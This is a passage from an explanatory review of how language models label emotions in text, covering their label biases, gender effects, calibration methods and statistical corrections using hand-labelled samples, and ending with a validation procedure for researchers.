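The researchers warn against treating disagreement among people as equivalent to variation in one model's answers. People disagree because they differ in background and in how they perceive a situation, whereas raising the temperature only makes the model's answers more random. The researchers used repeated sampling only to estimate the model's distribution over the labels.

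Their results at different temperatures support the warning. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, Llama's divergence fell from 0.636 to 0.568 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.575 to 0.554. But at a temperature of 1, the entropy correlations were still only about 0.20 to 0.21 for all four models. More randomness made the answers more varied, and so closer to human votes on average, but it did little to concentrate that variation on the comments people disagreed about.

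### Explicit emotion words

One proposed explanation for the differences between categories is that models do better on emotions that come with recognisable words. "Thanks" usually signals gratitude, but realization has no such word. Inoshita and colleagues gave each of the 28 categories a lexical transparency score, the average of two measures. The first is the similarity between the label word and the texts that carry the label, as computed by a language model. The second is the share of those texts that contain a word from an emotion lexicon for the category.

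They then measured how well the models' rates for each category tracked the annotators' rates from comment to comment. This agreement tended to be higher for more transparent categories, with a correlation of 0.51. It averaged 0.47 for the five most transparent categories (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) and 0.19 for the five least transparent (neutral, realization, approval, relief and disapproval).

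A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the differences in ranking among the categories. Most of that correlation came from the similarity measure, since the lexicon measure alone had a correlation of 0.28, which could easily be chance with 28 categories. Disagreement among annotators may also be part of the cause. Ben Khalifa and colleagues found that dialogue lines that people disagreed about often had no explicit emotion word, so a category with few telltale words may have unreliable reference labels as well as unreliable predictions, and unreliable labels limit how closely any model can agree with them.

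A label's transparency also does not predict whether a model will overuse it. Disapproval and relief both have low transparency scores, but GPT-5.4-mini overused disapproval by 18 points and relief by half a point.

Explicit words may also cause a model to overuse a label. Greschner and Klinger examined six arguments that GPT-4o mini had wrongly labelled as fear. All contained alarming words such as "accident", "cancer" and "explosion", but the dangers were remote or hypothetical, such as sharks getting cancer. The readers reported surprise, interest or no emotion. Six examples can't establish a cause, but the explanation fits the numbers, since a model that reacts to alarming words would detect most of the real fear and also label many other texts as fear. It would also fit the complaints sent to a company, where "worried" may be a polite formula.

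### Positive and negative before anything finer

Another possible explanation is that a model's internal representations of a text, the numbers it computes at each layer before it outputs a word, mainly separate pleasant from unpleasant texts. The model might then easily classify a comment as negative but confuse anger, annoyance and disapproval.

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) studied seven open models of about one to nine billion parameters. They grouped each model's representations of 36,308 GoEmotions comments by similarity, without using the emotion labels, and tried every number of groups from 2 to 35. In all seven models, the groups were most distinct when there were only two, and these largely matched positive and negative emotion. With positive and negative comments weighted equally, 78% to 84% fell in the matching group.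 With 28 groups, fear and nervousness fell together especially often, as did grief and sadness.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, reached a compatible result by another method. They trained simple classifiers on a model's representations to distinguish each pair of emotions, then drew a map that placed easily separated emotions far apart. The map was V-shaped, with neutral near the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. In Gemma-2-9B, 36 of 42 layers matched people's ratings of valence and arousal better than chance. In 16 layers, one direction stood out, which the researchers interpret as valence. They found the same general layout in Mistral-7B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

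The models' representations still contain the finer distinctions, however. Iyer and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the representations without changing the model, to predict the 28 labels. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.36 to 0.40, while the six larger models scored only 0.21 to 0.29 when choosing from the same labels. With seven broader categories, the probes reached 0.51 to 0.56. Choi and Weber's pairwise classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on average in Gemma-2-9B, but that figure is inflated because they used only the comments that the model had labelled correctly, about a fifth of the total.

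The probes' advantage doesn't prove that the models recognise fine-grained emotions but fail to report them. The probes were trained on GoEmotions labels, so they also learned how that dataset's annotators used words such as "approval". The models had only the label names, and their answers are affected by how probable each of those words is regardless of the text. To show that the models use the finer distinctions, researchers would have to change the models' internal representations and see whether the labels change.

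The valence explanation fits some of the observed errors. On EmoBank, the four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and dominance. The explanation would also account for Llama labeling too many comments with disapproval, anger, disgust and disappointment. It can't explain why models label neutral comments as negative, or why GPT-4o mini assigned fear to arguments that readers thought merely interesting, because those labels get the valence itself wrong. Nobody has examined a model's representations and its label bias on the same texts, and the models whose internals researchers can examine are mostly smaller than those analysts use.

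Choi and Weber used the representations to predict which of the model's labels were wrong. Wrongly labelled comments tended to lie near the boundary between the model's answer and the reference label. For Gemma-2-9B, a program that used only the distance from that boundary predicted whether a label was correct with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. The method needs labelled training texts and access to the model's internals. It was tested on known pairs of answer and reference label, but in practice an analyst wouldn't know which emotion to compare the answer with.

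### The gender of the person described or writing

A label can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, swapped "man" and "woman" and their pronouns, and had six models choose from 26 emotions. They report a significant gender difference for at least one emotion in GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Llama, and none in GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama. But only four of their 155 tests fell below the 5% threshold, and about eight would do so by chance if no model had any bias. The tests compared total counts, so they could miss changes that cancelled out across descriptions. Checking whether each description kept its labels after the swap would be more sensitive. They also tried to remove the bias from Mistral 7B. Telling it to disregard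 gender did not help, and adding a matched pair of examples raised the number of emotions with a significant difference from one to five. Fine-tuning on descriptions with both genders and identical labels lowered the number only from one to zero.

Evidence of a gender difference is stronger when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where users tag each post with their own mood. All nine language models they tested, and most older classifiers, made two kinds of error more often on men's posts than on women's. They confused positive posts with negative ones, and they labelled emotional posts neutral. The language models had at most 30 billion parameters and chose only among positive, negative and neutral, so the result may not hold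 for stronger models or specific emotions.

Human readers have the same difficulty. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, Smirnov and colleagues found that annotators misidentified the writer's emotion 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. Reference labels from outside readers would hide part of the problem, because the readers and the model would tend to miss the same emotions. Detecting that part requires the writers' own reports of what they felt.

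### Correcting the rates afterwards

An analyst who has some labelled texts can correct the model's answers without changing the model or the prompt. Inoshita and colleagues compared three such corrections. They fitted each one on four-fifths of the 2,000 GoEmotions comments and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every comment had been used for testing.

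Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens the model's distribution of emotions after the model has answered. It raises each emotion's share to the power 1/T, where T is a fixed number, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, shares of 0.80 for anger and 0.20 for sadness become 0.67 and 0.33. This can correct an overconfident model, but it applies the same adjustment to every emotion, so it can't reduce only an excess of disapproval labels.

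Bias correction subtracts each category's average excess from its share, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini splits its answers on a comment evenly between disapproval and annoyance. Subtracting the excesses in the earlier table gives 0.32 for disapproval and 0.40 for annoyance, and adding the shortfall for neutral gives 0.12. If we ignore the smaller adjustments to other categories, the rescaled shares are 0.38, 0.48 and 0.14. The correction improves the category totals, but it makes the same adjustment to every comment, so even a furious comment gets some neutral share.

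Isotonic regression learns a separate conversion for each emotion, from the share of the model's answers that include it to the share of annotators who chose it. Its only restriction is that a higher model share can never convert to a lower annotator share. For instance, it might learn that 30% of annotators choose disapproval when all of the model's answers include it, and 10% when half do. Comments with no sign of disapproval can then stay near zero. Öhman and Koufakou applied the same kind of flexible, order-preserving correction between classifiers trained on different datasets.

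These are the average divergences from the annotators after each correction:

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models, lowering their divergence by 12% to 14%, but it improved only 62% to 64% of the comments. For Qwen3-8B, isotonic regression and bias correction both made the results worse, and temperature scaling made almost no difference. Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-8B's already balanced profile, but its large excess of neutral answers doesn't quite fit that description. Many of those neutral answers may have been correct, so that lowering them all made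 the results worse overall. An analyst should test a correction on labelled texts that weren't used to fit it, and keep the original answers if it doesn't help.

A correction also fits only the collection it came from. The researchers deliberately included many comments with full agreement or full disagreement, so the right adjustments might differ even for GoEmotions as a whole. The adjustments would differ more for texts in which the emotions are more or less common.

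Inoshita and colleagues recommend human checks on a model's labels for any category where its rates correlate below 0.3 with the annotators'. By that rule, GPT-5.4-mini's labels could be used unchecked for only 12 of the 28 categories. No correction brought any of the four models close to the fine-tuned classifier's 0.299, and the team recommends fine-tuning wherever suitable labelled texts exist. However, that classifier was trained on more than 40,000 comments, and the study doesn't show how well one would do with the 1,600 that were enough to fit the corrections.

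## Using the labels to measure emotion in a collection of texts

People usually label emotion in thousands of messages to compare groups or periods, for example to find out whether fear rose after an announcement or whether one group of customers is angrier than another. Whether the conclusion is right depends on whether the labeling errors cancel out in the comparison, so it can be wrong even if most of the labels are right, or hold up despite many errors.

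### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) follows a long tradition in treating reliability as necessary for validity. However, reliability does not guarantee validity. If a model labels every complaint that contains the word "worried" as fear, inter-prompt reliability can be perfect even though the labels are wrong for customers who use the word out of politeness.

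Suppose an analyst wants to know whether fear became more common in a forum between March and April, and the true share of fearful posts rose from 20% to 30%. The shares the analyst measures also depend on the model's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of fearful posts that the model labels as fear. Specificity is the share of other posts that it does not label as fear.

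observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the observed rate for March is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 24%. A second prompt finds slightly more of the fearful posts but raises more false alarms:

| | March | April | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Prompt A (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90) | 24% | 31% | 7 |
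| Prompt B (sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.80) | 33% | 39.5% | 6.5 |

With either prompt, the measured rise in fear is about seven points, which is about a third less than the true rise. The errors in the March and April rates don't cancel, because false alarms come from posts without fear and April has fewer of those. Under prompt A, the observed rate is four points too high in March and one point too high in April. In general, the observed change is the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.70 for prompt A and 0.65 for prompt B.

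The prompts give very different estimates of the level of fear, so an analyst must use the same one throughout a study. Someone who used prompt B in March and prompt A in April would report that fear fell from 33% to 31%. A company that updates its model halfway through a study could cause the same problem without the analyst knowing.

### Recovering the true rates

If the analyst knows the sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

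true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For prompt A, the March rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20% and the April rate is (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 30%. For prompt B, (0.33 − 0.20) / 0.65 and (0.395 − 0.20) / 0.65 give the same two rates. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to the judgements of language models.

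The analyst has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from texts that people have labelled, and the formula magnifies any error in those estimates. The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Dividing by 0.70 multiplies an error by about 1.4, but a model with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.70 has a denominator of 0.20, which multiplies it by 5. When the denominator is zero, correction is impossible because the model applies the label equally often to texts with and without the emotion.

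The correction also fails if the model makes different errors in the groups being compared. Suppose 20% of the messages from each of two groups are angry, and the model's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B, perhaps because group B uses more slang that looks hostile. The observed rates are then 24% for group A and 32% for group B. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.85 gives 14% and 26%, which widens the gap from 8 points to 12. Both rates return to 20% only if each group is corrected with its own specificity.

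A high overall score can hide such a difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found this on a task unrelated to emotion, in which six language models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer judged whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Measured against another language model's verdicts, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the question put pressure on the model. With only 48 answers per condition, chance could explain part of that spread.

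A larger sample, in which the same 300 cases appeared under each condition, gave firmer evidence of distortion. Two conditions differed by 9.3 points in the scorer's labels but by only 2.3 in the reference model's, which was indistinguishable from zero. For another pair of conditions, Crayton corrected each condition separately, which lowered the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2. The 95% interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was far too wide to be useful because the error rates were estimated from only 48 answers per condition.

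### Errors that follow the variable under study

Researchers often go beyond comparing two groups and fit a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. The same problem arises there. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that when the model's label is the outcome,

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the label errors on the same variables

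The second term is zero only if the errors are unrelated to those variables, so a regression can be biased even when the average error is small. Suppose men and women each express sadness in 20% of their posts. The model detects 80% of the women's sad posts with a specificity of 0.90, but only 60% of the men's with a specificity of 0.95. It then labels 24% of the women's posts and 16% of the men's as sad. If each group wrote half the posts, the overall rate is correct at 20% and the average error is zero, but a regression would still show sadness as eight points more common in women's posts. The example is invented, but Smirnov and colleagues found that models miss emotion more often in men's posts.

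When the emotion label is the explanatory variable, random errors usually weaken the measured relationship. Suppose 20% of customers are angry, and half of the angry customers leave, compared with 10% of the others. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, a third of the customers labelled angry are not angry, and 5% of those not labelled angry are. As a result, 37% of the customers labelled angry leave, compared with 12% of the others, so the analyst would report that anger raises the chance of leaving by 25 percentage points when the real figure is 40.

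To see how much such errors matter in real data, Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, label financial news headlines as positive, negative or neutral, using nine prompts with each model. They then compared the labels with later share prices. The size and even the direction of the relationship depended on the combination of model and prompt.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of whether model labels lead to the same conclusions as human labels. It used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, one of which had 26 emotion categories. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, using the human labels and each model's labels. Even with the best models, the conclusions differed in about 31% of cases, and with small models they differed in about half. Missing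 a difference was more common than finding a false one. Rewording the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a different conclusion, and the kind of task explained 21%.

The 31% figure includes some trivial reversals, because a result counts as wrong even when it just reaches statistical significance with one set of labels and just misses it with the other. The newest models tested also date from 2025. But the team removed every text on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than emotion labelling usually is. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, so a researcher who wanted to find a difference could nearly always do so by choosing the model and prompt.

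### Using a random sample of hand labels

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the collection and use it to measure the model's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the simplest version, for an average or a rate:

corrected rate = model's rate on all other texts − (model's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose a model labels 24% of 10,000 complaints as angry. People label a further 400, chosen at random, and call 84 of them angry (21%). The model calls 100 of the same 400 angry (25%), so it is four points too high, and the corrected rate is 24 − 4 = 20%. The 95% interval is

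corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 400 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000)

The error is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct label. If the model raised 32 false alarms and missed 16 angry complaints, the variance of the errors is 0.118 and the interval is 20% ± 3.5 points. The hand labels alone would give 21% ± 4.0 points, so the 10,000 model labels narrow the interval only as much as about 130 extra hand labels would. A more accurate model, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, would shrink the interval to about ± 2.0 points, which would take nearly 1,600 hand labels without the model.

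When the model is poor, this method can give a wider interval than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, which sets how far to rely on the model:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (model's rate on all other texts − model's rate on the sample)

At λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the model's labels, and at λ = 1 the result is the same as before. The analyst picks the λ that gives the narrowest interval. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, which gives 20.4% ± 3.0 points.

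Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning, which extends the idea to regressions. They first train a small program on the hand-labelled texts to predict the human label from the model's label and other information. Each text then gets a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (hand label − prediction) / probability of being chosen for hand labelling

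Texts that nobody labelled by hand keep their prediction. Suppose an analyst hand-labels 4% of a collection, and one of those texts has a prediction of 0.7 for anger but the annotators found none. Its corrected label is 0.7 − 0.7 / 0.04, or −16.8. That value makes no sense for a single text, but the text represents 25 texts in the collection, and the corrected labels average out to the right value across the whole collection. The analyst then uses the corrected labels as the outcome in the regression. The method works however biased the model is, as long as every text has a known, nonzero probability of being chosen for hand-labelling.

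One of the tests by Egami and colleagues concerned emotion. An open model from 2023, flan-ul2, sorted 498 texts into six emotions with 70% accuracy, and the team estimated the share of each emotion many times over with 100 randomly chosen hand labels. These are the averages over the six emotions:

| Labels used | Bias in points | Typical error in points | How often the 95% interval held the true share |
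|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67% |
| 100 hand labels only | 0.1 | 3.7 | 94% |
| Both, with the correction | 0.1 | 3.2 | 94% |

The uncorrected shares were typically a little closer to the truth than the corrected ones, but the correction gave intervals that reflected the actual uncertainty. On a misinformation task the model was more accurate, at 78%, but its bias was nine percentage points and its intervals almost never contained the true share. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the estimated rates are reliable.

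Ludwig and colleagues tested their version of the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained annotators had sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, kept the human labels for 250 of them and used these to correct the regression coefficients estimated from the model's labels. The bias almost disappeared, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The corrected coefficients were also more precise than those from the 250 human labels alone, for every model, prompt and topic they tried. The results were similar with 125 human labels.

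Baumann and colleagues had less encouraging results. With 100 hand labels and no model, they found a false difference in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed hand labels and uncorrected model labels. The corrections also controlled false differences, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because uncorrected labels give intervals that are too narrow, so analysts who use them find more differences, real or not. An analyst with a small sample can expect many inconclusive results.

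All these methods need a sample that represents the collection. A sample of difficult texts helps the analyst find problems but gives a misleading picture of how common they are. In Crayton's study, the scorer's precision for one condition was 0.67 among deliberately difficult answers and 0.96 in a balanced sample. The analyst also can't reuse texts used to choose the prompt, since the model will look better on those than on the rest of the collection. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises keeping the hand-labelled set out of prompt examples and training data, and including enough texts from each subgroup the analyst plans to study.

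### Several prompts, samples and models

Camuffo and colleagues propose reducing the variation in the labels before any correction. Their protocol uses *P* prompts with the same meaning, *S* repeated answers to each prompt, and *M* models from different families. For a single label per text, they recommend three to five prompts, 20 answers to each prompt and two models, with a minimum of three prompts, ten answers and one model. The analyst takes the majority label over the answers, then over the prompts, then over the models. If the kappa for agreement between prompts or models is below 0.6, they suggest a statistical method that gives more weight to the more reliable labellers. If it is below 0.4, they recommend having people label the texts or redesigning the task.

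Their evidence comes from business research. They asked models which of two business descriptions was better, and measured how far the answers moved when they changed something else:

- Rewording the prompt without meaning to change it moved the result by up to 28 percentage points.
- Saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed one of the businesses moved it by 12 to 13 points.
- Asking the model to judge as an environmental activist instead of the founder moved it by 85 points.

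The 85 points are weak evidence of instability, since an activist and a founder may well have different views of a business. The other two results are more worrying, but all three concern the same pair of descriptions, and small changes have the largest effect on close choices between similar texts. When six models made the choice 20 times each, the average kappa between them was only 0.026. That figure is not very informative, because kappa measures agreement across different items and here there was only one. A more useful result is that five of the models chose the first business at least 75% of the time and the sixth chose the second business 85% of the time.

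Emotion labelling may be much steadier, as it was for the leading systems that Piccolo and colleagues tested, at least with four emotions to choose from. Using the full protocol on every text would also be wasteful. With three prompts, two models and ten answers for each combination, 10,000 texts need 600,000 answers. A random sample of 400 texts needs 24,000 and shows how much each choice matters.

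In the forum example, both prompts understate the rise in fear, so any average of them would too. Camuffo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who tests hypotheses with the labels to also have experts label 5% to 10% of the collection.

### A procedure for emotion

The following steps combine these methods. At each step, the analyst should fix the pass mark before seeing the results.

| Step | Pass mark | If it fails |
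|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim: the emotion, whose judgement counts, the groups or periods to compare, and the smallest difference that matters | A colleague can say which result would contradict the claim | Narrow the claim |
| 2. Have at least two people label a development set from written definitions | Kappa of at least 0.4 for each emotion in the claim | Rewrite the definitions or merge categories; if agreement stays low, drop the emotion |
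| 3. Choose the model, label words and prompt on the development set, then freeze them | The F1 set in advance for that emotion, in every group | Try another model or prompt, or label by hand |
| 4. On a large sample from each group, run three or more prompt variants with different option orders, each at least twice, on two models | The variants are equivalent, as defined below | Report only corrected results |
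| 5. Draw a new random sample from each group and have people label it without seeing the model's answers | The corrected interval is narrower than the one from the hand labels alone | Report the hand labels alone |
| 6. Correct the comparison, measuring the errors separately in each group | The 95% interval excludes zero, or the 90% interval lies inside the smallest difference that matters | Report that the data can't decide, or label more texts |
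| 7. Repeat the comparison with labels from another dataset's definition of the emotion | The direction stays the same | Say which definition gives which answer |

Camuffo and colleagues set the kappa threshold of 0.4 for agreement between prompts or models, but it is a demanding standard for people who label emotion. MELD's annotators would barely meet it, and EmoryNLP's would fall far short. An analyst may prefer a lower threshold, but would then need more annotators for each text.

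Step 4 needs a margin for equivalence, which is the largest difference between variants that the analyst would ignore. It should be clearly smaller than the difference that matters in step 1. If a company would hire more staff after a three-point rise in anger, a margin of one point keeps the hiring decision from depending on the choice of prompt. The test applies to the quantity in the claim. For the forum, that is the rise in fear, which is 7 points with prompt A and 6.5 with prompt B. The analyst resamples the posts many times, recalculates the gap between the two rises each time and takes the range of the middle 90% of results. If the range is −0.2 to 0.8 points, the prompts are equivalent within one point. If it is −1.5 to 2.5, the test hasn't shown that they are equivalent, even though the range includes zero, because the gap could be as large as 2.5 points. Failing to find a difference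 is weak evidence that there is none, particularly in a small sample.

The forum prompts could pass this test for the rise but would fail it for the level, where they differ by nine points. They could pass it for the rise even if both were wrong about it, so steps 5 and 6 are also needed. A study that fails step 4 can still continue. Ludwig and colleagues point out that correcting each version with the same hand labels makes them all estimate the same quantity, so any remaining differences should be due to chance.

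At step 6, correcting each group separately from the start is safer than doing so only if a test finds that the model's errors differ between the groups. With small samples, the test can miss a real difference. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of about 20% and 30% requires 292 texts without the emotion in each group.

Step 7 is there because classifiers trained on different datasets gave opposite answers about whether surprise had become more common in the same tweets.

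The analyst should publish enough for someone else to repeat the measurement and to see what did not work:

- the full prompts, the label set with its definitions, and the rules for answers outside the list
- the model's name and version, the dates of the runs and the settings, including the temperature
- every model and prompt tried, along with any step that failed
- the instructions to the annotators, each person's labels, and the probability with which each text entered the sample
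- for each group, the counts of correct labels, false alarms and missed cases
- the corrected and uncorrected results, both with intervals

Publishing the failed attempts matters most, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a result came from one planned analysis or was the best of fifty. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance. Camuffo and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of labelled texts and running the model on them again whenever the provider changes it.

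### What it costs

Most of the expense is people's time. Niu and colleagues measured labelling speeds of 18 to 25 seconds per comment. At that rate, three people who each label 400 texts need six to just over eight hours in total, plus time to write definitions and train the labellers.

Comparing two rates takes more hand labels than estimating one. If people label 200 posts from March and 200 from April in the forum example, and the model labels 5,000 from each month with prompt A, the corrected rise in fear is 10 points, with an interval of about 3 to 17. This is enough to show that fear rose, but a true rise of five points would probably go undetected. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many hand labels a planned comparison needs, given the number of model labels. If the model's labels carry no information, the formulas give the same number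 as for a study without a model.

Rare emotions take the most hand-labelling to measure. If 2% of texts express fear, a random sample of 400 contains about eight that do. An analyst can instead hand-label one in ten of the texts that the model labelled as fear and one in fifty of the others, then count each text in the first group ten times and each in the second fifty times. If the model labelled 500 of 10,000 texts as fear, this takes 240 hand labels, 50 of them for the texts most likely to express fear. The method by Egami and colleagues allows such unequal sampling, but the analyst can't skip the texts that the model didn't label as fear, because they include the cases it missed.

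Labeling a small collection entirely by hand may be simplest. An analyst who must hand-label 400 of 1,000 texts gains little from using the model.

### When the hand labels are wrong too

All these corrections treat the hand labels as the truth, but annotators often disagree about emotion. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 items with known labels and two imperfect annotators whose mistakes tended to fall on the same difficult items. Using the annotators' labels as the truth in the standard correction made a relationship with a true strength of 1 look weaker by at least 0.41, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Majority voting did not help, because it can't remove mistakes that the annotators share. The estimated overall rate was off by less than one percentage point, since false alarms and missed cases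 nearly cancelled in these simulations. Hand labels may therefore be good enough for estimating a rate but too noisy for estimating a relationship.

Chew and Williams's remedy is to have an expert review some of the hand-labelled items. They use the expert's decisions to adjust the annotators' labels, then use the adjusted labels to correct the model's. This removed the bias in the simulations. On Wikipedia comments that annotators had checked for personal attacks, it came close to the labels of a separate panel, which were treated as the truth. In both the simulations and the Wikipedia test, it was generally more precise than using only the items that the expert had seen. They suggest hand-labelling 10% to 20% of the collection and having the expert review 10% to 25% of that. The expert should mostly review items on which the annotators disagree, but must also review some on which they agree,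 to catch shared mistakes.

This works for careless mistakes and misread instructions. It works less well for emotion, because an expert may know no more than the annotators about what the writer felt, and Chew and Williams say their method can only recover what the expert would decide. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models at all where disagreement among experts is meaningful in itself. Followed strictly, that advice would rule out much of the research on emotion in text.

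A more practical answer is to make the claim match the labels. Readers can define "the share of posts that at least two of three readers would call fearful", and a correction can estimate it, even if some writers would dispute it. Ludwig and colleagues reject the alternative of defining the emotion as whatever a particular model says it is. Every new model would then change the definition, and nobody would know what to conclude if most prompts showed a rise and the others showed a fall.

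Smirnov and colleagues found that outside readers misread men's emotions more often than women's. If such readers supply the hand labels, the correction leaves that difference in place. The labels could then support the claim that women's posts strike readers as sadder, but not that the women were sadder.
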